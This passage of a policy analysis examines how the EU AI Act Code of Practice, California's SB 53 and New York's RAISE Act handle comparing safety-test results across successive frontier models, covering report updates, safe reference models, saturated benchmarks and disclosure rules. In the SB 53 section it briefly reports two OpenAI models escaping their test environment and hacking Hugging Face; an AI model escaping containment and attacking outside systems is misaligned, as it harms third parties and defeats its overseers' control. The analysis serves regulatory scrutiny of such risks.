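The reporting requirements also depend on whether a model counts as a new version or a new model, which the glossary does not make clear. Measure 7.6 treats further training after the main training run, additional tools and more computing power during use as changes to an existing model. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra by training GPT-6 Astra further, GPT-6.2 Astra is arguably a new version, and OpenAI would have to compare the two models' scores and update the existing report. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a new model, OpenAI must write a new report but only needs to include the high-level comparison. A signatory may write one report for several models only if it cannot explain its risk management for one without referring to the others.

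### When a signatory must update a report

A Model Report contains the signatory's justification for accepting the model's risks. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in the model's abilities or use, material improvements in evaluation methods, and developments that cast doubt on how well earlier tests predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

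Better methods can therefore require a developer to reassess an older model. An update calls for a new full risk assessment, which calls for state-of-the-art tests. The developer would then run the new test on the older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol when it introduced its recent hacking tests. This could produce the overlap run that is missing when a developer gives a harder test only to its newest model.

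But a signatory does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It may also conclude that the new method does not change its judgement of the old model. That conclusion would be easy to defend if the signatory had just judged a stronger model acceptable.

A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as the tools and computing power available to it) have not changed, or if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month. It is also exempt if, for every identified risk, the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted earlier model.

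Frequent releases make the six-month timetable for updates less important. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If these are separate models, GPT-5.6 will probably no longer be among OpenAI's most capable in January 2027, six months after its release. The AI Office would then receive a series of first reports and few periodic updates.

Developers have reason to object to periodic updates because of the staff time they take. The Code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most kinds of risk and test, and it names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation. Updates may also occupy the experts needed to test the next model, which is likely to be more dangerous. Lawmakers are also concerned about the burden of the AI Act. The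 European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledged that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance with the Act more burdensome than expected. It eased several other duties but left Article 55 unchanged.

The reply to this objection is that the exceptions remove most of the pointless work, and that a model can become more dangerous without being changed. For example, OpenAI and Zeng et al. got large gains from GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 without altering the model, and a report written at launch would not have captured those gains.

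This example also shows a weakness in the exception for unchanged models. A signatory might invoke it when outsiders, rather than the signatory itself, have found a better way to use the model. The separate duty to update a report whose justification no longer holds would still apply, but the signatory would be the first to judge whether the discovery was important enough to require an update.

### A test dropped between two models

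Suppose a developer tests model A on a set of hacking challenges and reports a score of 80%. The developer then replaces the set with a harder one before releasing model B, and reports only model B's score on the new set.

An updated Model Report must contain a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report changed. Model B's report is a new document, not an update of model A's, so it needs no changelog. Model A's report is still an accurate record of the tests run on A, so retiring one of those tests is not in itself a reason to revise it. The AI Office therefore receives two accurate reports, and the retirement does not have to be noted in either.

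The outcome can be different if the developer changes the test at another point or for another reason:

| What the developer does | Is a changelog due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the test out of a new model's first report | No | Only updated reports need one |
| Removes the test when it updates the same model's report | Yes, in that report | The changelog covers changes to the report |
| Finds a flaw in a test that was essential to its justification for accepting an earlier model's risks | Yes, in the earlier model's report | The flaw undermines the justification |
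| Finds a flaw in a test that made little difference to the justification | Probably not | The justification still holds |
| Replaces a test that its Framework uses to define a risk tier | Yes, in the Framework | Every update of the Framework needs a changelog |

The last case could reveal a change that affects several models at once. Risk tiers must be measurable, and if a developer defined one by the score on a named test and later switched to a different test, it would have to explain why in its Framework. However, the Code requires only a high-level description of the developer's methods. A developer can define a tier in words and keep the list of tests elsewhere, as OpenAI does with its High threshold in biology. OpenAI could replace all four tests behind that threshold without changing the definition.

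### New methods and repeated tests

The Code's quality rules push developers towards new tests. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as at the forefront of research and beyond best practice. Appendix 3.2 applies the same standard to elicitation, which must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which the developer expects customers to use it. If attackers get better harnesses, the developer must use better ones too. A developer that kept last year's harness in a hacking test for comparability, and relied on that test alone, could breach this rule.

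Other parts of the Code support continuity. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that someone who uses the same data, code, techniques and conditions gets consistent results. This rule is for confirming a result on the same model, but comparing that model with a later one takes nearly the same material. An evaluator who has the questions, code and settings from Astra's test can also run it on Astra's successor.

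The glossary lists ways to demonstrate reproducibility, such as securely giving test data and code to the AI Office or using public tools and technical standards. These are only examples, so a signatory could instead rely on peer review, which would not give the AI Office the test data or code.

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give their evaluation teams past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. It also calls for enough computing power to rerun tests. Both provisions cover the independent outside evaluators whom signatories must generally involve, and they must include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report. If a developer used the same evaluator each time, the AI Office could receive a useful series of reports, like the one Irregular has produced for OpenAI's models. The Code does not require developers to keep the same evaluator or evaluators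 to keep the same test.

Signatories can run both new tests to judge the danger and old ones to measure the change. They must also run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life. These need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so repeating an unchanged automated test would be suitable. However, the Code doesn't require signatories to repeat old tests, though it clearly requires them to keep up with the state of the art.

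### What the AI Office could reconstruct

The AI Office could do some of the comparison itself. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide it on request. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, and of their reasons for choosing particular methods if they rely on those methods to comply. The AI Office could therefore ask why a test disappeared, even if the signatory had no duty to volunteer the reason. It is less clear how long signatories must keep this second group of records, because the ten-year clause comes before them in the text.

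With two sets of records, officials could look for tests run on both models, check whether the settings matched and ask for any missing details. If the models had no test in common, the records would not be enough, and one model would have to be run on the other's test. The Commission has the power to evaluate models, but the Code requires signatories to preserve documents, not models. Its security rules account for the possibility that a company will delete a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would make an overlap run with the old model impossible.

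Such work takes skilled staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that critics in the EU were complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement by October. The Digital Omnibus legally entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, but the amount is decided in the EU's budget procedure.

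The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). However, documents alone do not show whether the reported results are right. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, signatories including two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

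### What the public receives

Outsiders have much weaker rights than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Model Report only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, an accepted earlier one.

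A summary could meet these conditions without containing any scores. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are far more detailed, so the Code does little to explain their contents. California's SB 53 is more directly relevant to these documents because it requires a public transparency report. Article 55 also obliges officials to keep the information they receive confidential, so the AI Office might be able to connect two models' results while researchers could not. The Code allows a signatory to be more open by submitting its Model Report through a public link.

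Another provision could help outsiders more, because independent evaluators could use it to run the same test on every new model and publish the results. After a model's release, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But evaluators would have to choose to repeat the test, and signatories set the criteria for selecting them. Signatories also need not offer this access for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

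### Standards, templates and revision

The Code lists the contents of a Model Report but does not prescribe a layout or common units. Measure 3.4 lets a signatory express its estimate of a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form. A company could describe the hacking risk of one model as "moderate" and give a range of probabilities for its next model, and both reports would comply.

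The Commission has used standard forms for other purposes. The Code's Transparency Chapter includes a form for documenting models, and Christoph notes that there is also a template for reporting serious incidents. In February 2026 he urged the AI Office to publish a similar template for evaluation results before enforcement began. In October, more than two months after enforcement began, GovAI found that biological evaluations were still hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and formats differed. It recommended a standard format for reporting how much help a model gives with biological tasks.

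A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code as the main way to show compliance, but according to Christoph, the European standards bodies were working mainly on high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. In September 2026, the European Commission still presented the July 2025 text as the current Code.

The Code could be revised within the existing rules. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to monitor whether codes achieve their objectives and to publish its assessment of their adequacy. Christoph also mentions a two-year review cycle, which would bring a review in mid-2027 if it runs from the Code's publication. Making results comparable over time would need only small changes. Measure 7.3 could require providers to compare a model's scores with those of their previous model, and the changelog requirement could extend to the first report on a new model.

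## The EU rule for comparing a new model with an earlier safe one

Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice reduces a signatory's duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not outscore the older one by more than a small margin on suitable tests. Here Samwald and colleagues made several duties depend on a direct comparison of scores, while elsewhere the Code requires only a general description of how a new model differs from its predecessors.

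Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explained the rule's purpose using Anthropic's three model sizes. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has very few specific duties for the other two, provided they have similar safeguards. A developer can also apply the rule to a later model, but must then make a comparison over time.

### The conditions

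The Code calls the older model a safe reference model. This status applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model may be a reference for biology but not for hacking. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, the signatory has accepted its risks and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
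2. The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The cut-off date allows some powerful models that never went through the Code's process to serve as reference models. On the day the Code was published, the experts who had led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Their statement is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A new model with Opus 4 as its reference would need safeguards comparable to Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards.

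The second condition largely confines the comparison to a developer's own models. The Code assumes that a signatory knows enough about another company's model only if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. This restriction limits a problem that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identified in companies' own policies, several of which measure risk relative to competitors. Doing so could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

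A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under these conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
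3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the signatory has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The last condition covers dangers that scores do not measure. For example, the Code lists scalability as a possible source of risk. So a model that matched its predecessor's hacking score but cost a tenth as much to run might not qualify, because attackers could run many more copies of it.

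### The duties that fall away

| Duty | When the signatory is exempt |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updated Model Report every six months | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | If the model qualifies, though the Code does not specify on how many risks |
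| Public summary of the Framework | If all the signatory's models qualify |

The signatory must still write a Model Report and explain in it how the two models meet the conditions and why the signatory involved no outside evaluators.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, also allows lighter evaluations and simpler reporting. Appendix 2 of the Code gives some support for this by referring to "reduced" parts of the risk assessment. But the Code also requires signatories to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, so the usual standards for rigour and elicitation apply.

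### Why the older model may need new tests

A reference model from 2025 may have no scores on the best benchmarks of late 2026. The signatory then has to run the older model on the newer test (an overlap run). The Code doesn't state this duty outright, but without both scores, a signatory can't show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model. The signatory could reuse an old result if the benchmark is still state of the art and the test conditions match.

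Differences in elicitation give the signatory another reason to retest the reference model. If it tests the new model with a better harness than it used for the reference model, the new model may score higher for that reason alone and lose the exemption. Testing both with the better harness avoids this, but it can also cast doubt on whether the reference model was safe. Suppose the signatory accepted the reference model's hacking risk when the model scored 20%, and the better harness raises its score to 60%. A new model that also scores 60% is no more capable than the reference model, but the signatory accepted the risk on the basis of the lower score.

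### Equal scores on a saturated test

Suppose both models answer 98 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, the standard error of each score is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 100), or 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2 points, so the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 4 points. The formula is only approximate for scores this close to the maximum. Giving both models the same questions can narrow the interval, but only if the models tend to miss the same ones.

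A difference of less than 4 points can matter a lot in a long task. If a model must complete 20 steps in a row and gets each right 96% of the time, it finishes the task in 44% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in 82%. Two models with these different per-step rates could both score 98 out of 100.

If both models had scored 50 out of 100, the interval would have been wider, at about plus or minus 14 points. The narrower interval doesn't make the saturated test better, because it only describes how often the models correctly answer questions of that difficulty. A signatory could reduce the interval to about plus or minus 1 point with 1,500 such questions and still not learn which model is better at harder tasks.

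The Code has some protection against this. Its definition of "state of the art" requires a test to be at the forefront of research, and one that the leading models have mastered hardly qualifies, though the Code does not mention saturation. The glossary also suggests large samples and measures of statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. With 100 questions per model, a real improvement from 95% to 98% would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

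The signatory must also allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". A sound way to do this is to decide in advance how large an increase would be tolerable, then check that the whole interval for the increase lies below that limit. If the limit is 2 points and both models score 98 out of 100, the new model fails this check, because it could still be 4 points better. The Code gives no figure for the margin and does not define "negligible" or "minor". The experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office for continuing guidance on how to comply, which could include such figures.

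### Small increases over several releases

A series of minor increases could add up to a major one. Suppose a reference model scores 50% and each of the next ten models scores one point more than the one before. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, it never has to justify an increase of more than one point, even though the tenth model scores ten points higher than the reference model.

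Appendix 2.1 probably prevents this, because it requires a reference model released after the Code's publication to have completed the full risk assessment. Under Appendix 2.2, a model that loses its reference must complete all "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This implies that a model that used the exemptions has not completed the full assessment, so the developer would have to compare all ten models with the original.

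A signatory could make a weaker argument for the opposite reading, that a model lawfully assessed without outside evaluators has still completed the process the Code required for it. In support, the signatory could cite Measure 1.2, which requires the full assessment before any model goes on the market and contains no exception for similarly safe models. But this reading leaves the words about exempted parts with little meaning and defeats the purpose of the condition.

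Even a comparison with the original model may miss the accumulated increase if the test is too small. On a 100-question test, the difference between 50% and 60% is within the margin of error. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 4 points, so the test would detect the ten-point rise but not a single one-point step.

A developer can legitimately raise the baseline by putting a later model through the full assessment. It must then judge that model's risks against its own risk tiers, and cannot rely on the model being only slightly different from the last one. The protection depends on where the developer has set those tiers.

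### When a reference model loses its status

If a reference model no longer meets the conditions, the signatory has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it. Otherwise it must complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. Six months is long compared with the roughly two months between flagship model releases at a company such as OpenAI.

Other duties may apply sooner. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" may be a reason to update a Model Report, and the Code defines similar models to include safe reference models. An incident with the reference model could therefore require the signatory to reassess, within a reasonable time, the models that relied on it. If the signatory finds their risks unacceptable, it must act on them without waiting for the six months to end.

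### Google DeepMind's use of earlier results

Outsiders may not learn when a signatory uses Appendix 2, because the signatory gives its justification in the confidential Model Report. Companies' public policies do not always mention the option either. xAI's framework (xAI, 2026) adopts much of the Code's vocabulary, but its rules for assessing and accepting risk have no provision for similarly safe models. They require a full assessment at least once a year and allow smaller evaluations when xAI releases an updated model.

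Google DeepMind has published arguments that closely resemble Appendix 2 but do not cite it. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of the company's critical capability levels (its thresholds for severe risk). Google therefore relied on the larger model's results, much as in Campos's example.

The argument was less straightforward for later models. Google DeepMind relied on results for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro in both *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). It found no material increase in performance in the areas its safety framework covers, and ran extra hacking tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold in that area. But Gemini 3.6 Flash was far better at programming than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 49% to the older model's 12% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks,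 and 63.9% to 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

METR lists MLE-Bench as an example of a test for loss of control. If the benchmark is relevant to that risk, Gemini 3.6 Flash would not meet the Code's requirement that all scores be lower or equal, and a gain of 21 points is hard to call minor. Google may have had internal results that supported its conclusion, but readers can't check that conclusion from the model card, which contains no scores from dangerous-capability tests.

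The reference model's score also changed between the two cards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.3% on Terminal-bench 2.1 in the May card and 73.8% in the July card, although both cards name the same harness. Neither card explains the change, which reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead over the older model from 5.9 points to 2.4.

Google avoided a chain of small comparisons by comparing both models with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then carrying out a new assessment for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). That model reached alert thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no critical level. In the weapons tests, some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios, which a light-weight benchmark could easily have missed. Google relied on these results when it released the next model a month later, as described in Google DeepMind's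 *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

### More capable successors

A clearly more capable successor cannot qualify under Appendix 2. The signatory must assess it in full but does not have to run the old and new models on the same test. The rule therefore produces comparable scores when the two models have nearly the same abilities, but does not require them when the new model is much more capable. For example, GPT-6 Astra was so far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking that it could not have qualified on that risk. OpenAI published both models' scores, but Appendix 2 gave it no reason to.

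Astra's eligibility for the exemption would have been less clear in biology. OpenAI would have had to argue that Astra's lead in predicting the effects of mutations was minor and did not materially increase the risk. It could instead have given up the exemption and assessed Astra in full, which any signatory may do even when two models are practically equal.

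## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish information about their safety tests, whereas the EU's Model Reports go to officials in confidence. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature declared that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required. The Act's duties are mandatory, but a developer can meet them with summaries in its own format and does not have to make results comparable from one model to the next.

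Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect in January 2027. New York's new oversight office and Illinois's yearly audits could make reports more consistent, though neither law directly requires consistency.

### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. Every report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

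Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have to report on tests. Section 22757.12(c)(2) requires them to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part and what other steps they took to follow their frontier AI framework, the published rules by which they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

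The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human supervision, or a model's escape from control. Developers can leave out tests unrelated to these dangers, such as ARC-AGI-3.

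The Act does not specify how detailed a summary must be. A developer could state that it ran four biology tests and found no catastrophic risk, without giving any scores. It does not have to describe the harness, the reasoning effort or the number of attempts, although in an EU Model Report it would have to explain how it ran the tests and elicited the model's abilities.

A system card can serve as the transparency report. OpenAI and Anthropic publish cards that are far more detailed than the Act requires, so both could shorten them considerably without breaking this rule. Under Section 22757.12(c)(4), developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures. A developer could therefore lawfully decline to run its previous model on each new test, even if every other company did so.

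The Act is more specific about critical safety incidents. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting mechanism and lists four items that the mechanism must include, such as the date and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. No agency has a similar power to prescribe a form for test results. If "standardized" means only that all large developers must cover the same topics, the Act achieves that, but two reports on the same topics may still have no test in common.

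Lawmakers considered a somewhat firmer rule in July 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), its amendments would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their transparency reports and to disclose when a model exceeded one. This would have given readers a simple record of which models were above each threshold. The final text puts thresholds in the framework and only requires the transparency report to summarise the assessments made under it.

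### A biology test dropped between two models

Suppose a large developer reports that model A scored 40% on a set of virology questions, then retires the set. It gives model B a different biology test and publishes only that result. Whether SB 53 requires an explanation depends mainly on whether the developer's framework names the old test.

If a developer stops using a test that its framework names as a way of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, it has to amend the framework to remove the test. If the change is "material", section 22757.12(b)(2) requires the developer to publish the amended framework and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material". Replacing the only biology test would almost certainly be material, but replacing one of ten might not be.

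This rule gives readers some notice, but the justification accompanies the framework, so someone who reads only model B's report may never see it. If the developer amends the framework on the day it releases model B, the justification may not appear until a month after the launch. The developer does not have to publish B's score on the old test or A's score on the new one, so readers would know that the test changed and why, but not how much the models differ.

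The developer would take a greater legal risk by skipping the test without amending the framework. The full Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that names a test in its framework can therefore be required to run that test until it amends the framework.

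That gives developers a reason not to name tests in their frameworks, and the Act does not clearly prevent this. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds, which leaves the level of detail open. OpenAI's definition of the High threshold in biology, for example, already names no tests.

If the virology test appears only in model A's system card, no clause plainly applies. Model B's report must summarise the assessments of model B, so a developer that never ran the old test on model B has nothing to summarise for that test. The Act also does not require one report to refer to another. OpenAI explained why it retired its capture-the-flag challenges and published final scores for the two biology tests it dropped because of their flaws, but on this reading SB 53 did not clearly require it to do either.

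The developer might also run the old test on model B and leave the result out of the report. Because the Act requires only summaries, this may be lawful as long as the summary is not misleading. If the developer instead redacts the result to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted document for five years. These duties arguably don't apply if the developer never included the result in its summary, in which case readers may not know that anything is missing.

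California's attorney general could argue for a broader duty, under which a summary of results should let outsiders see how a model differs from its predecessor. Section 5 of the Act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the finding on standardised reporting is evidence of those purposes. But the Legislature also wrote that following best practice in disclosure is optional, and a court would find it hard to make it a duty based on a finding.

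### The ban on misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. This could indirectly require comparable results when a developer claims that either has changed.

Suppose model B's card states that biological risk has not materially increased since model A. If the developer had run the old test on B and seen the score rise from 40% to 70%, the attorney general would have a strong case. The case would be weaker if the developer had never run the old test. The claim would have less evidence behind it, but the attorney general would have to show that it was misleading and that the difference was material.

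If the card makes no comparison, there may be no statement to challenge. A partial account can mislead by omission, but the Act has no general duty to mention everything a reader might want to know.

The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that replaces a saturated test and reports the new score accurately would normally qualify, especially since its competitors do the same. Smaller changes are even harder to challenge. OpenAI did not point out that it had shortened its virology test, but Astra's score on the shorter version was accurate, and the card included a general warning against comparing scores across cards.

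Such a warning is truthful and takes a developer much less work than running an old model on a new test, so the ban could lead cautious developers to make fewer comparisons.

Enforcement is limited too. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine companies up to 3% of global turnover.

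The attorney general may also need inside information, since outsiders can't see which results a developer has left out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. These employees may include the people who run the tests. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. An evaluator could use these protections to report a misleading claim. But if the evaluator's only complaint was that the company had changed a test without explanation, it would be difficult to identify a violation.

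### Standards that a developer adopts

The framework must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body required evaluators to run an anchor test or report test conditions in a fixed form, a developer would have to address that standard in its framework.

The developer would not have to adopt the standard. It could state that it uses the standard only as guidance, or that it follows only some parts. But if it promised to follow the standard in full, it would have to keep that promise or risk a penalty for breaching its own framework. It could later withdraw the promise by amending the framework and publishing a justification.

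This route is more promising than the ban on misleading statements because a standard can specify exactly what a comparable result requires. California could also benefit from better standards without amending SB 53. But the route works only if a suitable standard exists and developers choose to commit to it, and a developer that expects to change its tests every few months has good reason to commit to as little as possible.

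### Regular reports and the yearly review

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Officials could use them to track how a risk develops between releases, but the Act does not specify what they must contain and exempts them from public-records requests.

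The Act also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update them. The review does not cover the contents or format of transparency reports. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so any update needs a new law.

Two other yearly reports begin in 2027, and neither has to cover test results. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about safety incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports.

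The definitions still matter for comparisons over time because they determine which models need a report. If a developer trained a more capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would not require a transparency report for it, and the public series of reports could stop just as abilities increased. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argued that the definition should change with the technology, and warned that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless models.

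### SB 53 in its first year

Developers publish transparency reports on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state, so the Act produces no official count of how many appeared in 2026. Outsiders would have difficulty counting them because a system card can serve as a transparency report without being labelled as one.

An incident in July 2026 showed the Act's limits. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules then in force, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The Act's definitions help explain why the incident wasn't covered, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death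 or bodily injury, and a transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model.

In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to change SB 53, calling for a stronger version of a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. With these changes, the state would learn more about accidents that happen before a model's release, but test results would not be easier to compare.

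The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI around the end of September and said the department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging in the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

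The lawsuit's two main claims are violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that both claims depended on novel and untested arguments. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public, but because neither main claim is brought under SB 53, the case is unlikely to settle how courts will interpret that law's ban on misleading statements.

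### California's audit laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent AI assessment in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess the safety and risks of AI systems, according to the Governor's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom then ordered state agencies to implement both laws quickly. His order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

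The governor's account of the two laws covers who may assess a model and how trustworthy the assessors must be, but does not mention repeating tests or using a common format. The laws could still help, because an outside organisation that assessed each new model from several developers would have reason to keep its methods consistent. Irregular's attack exercises for OpenAI show how useful a recurring outside test can be. But if each developer used a different organisation, or changed organisations between models, the audits could make results less comparable across developers or over time.

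Relying on auditors also raises practical doubts. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits while their lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It includes the same finding about the need for standardised reporting and requires the same summaries of risk assessments and their results, which developers can publish in a system card. Developers must also justify a material change to their framework within 30 days.

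New York's wording differs from California's in two small ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" matters such as thresholds, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. This gives New York a better argument that a framework should name the important tests. If a framework names a test, dropping that test is more likely to require a published justification. New York also left out California's clause making best practice in disclosure optional. The omission removes the strongest textual objection to a stricter reading, though it does not make best practice compulsory.

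A more important difference is that New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to implement the Act. This office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It could try to use that power to specify what a summary of test results must contain, such as each test's name and version, the settings and the previous model's score. Developers could object that the Act requires only summaries and that the office may not add new duties. A rule about presentation would be easier to defend than one that required developers to run more tests.

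The office might also use the disclosure statement that every large developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The office prescribes the form of this statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office", so it could ask for a list of the safety tests a developer currently uses. A court might not allow this, because the items that the Act lists are mainly about ownership, addresses and contacts. A developer must renew its statement every two years and after any material change to the information in it. If a court allowed the list, dropping an important test could require the developer to notify the state, even if it had never named the test in its framework.

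From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report containing any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes it recommends to the Act. The office could use the report to point out that two developers' results were not comparable, or to propose a common format. California's yearly review does not have this scope. Developers share the costs of administering New York's Act, so the office does not depend entirely on the state's general budget. New York's penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

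### Illinois's SB 315

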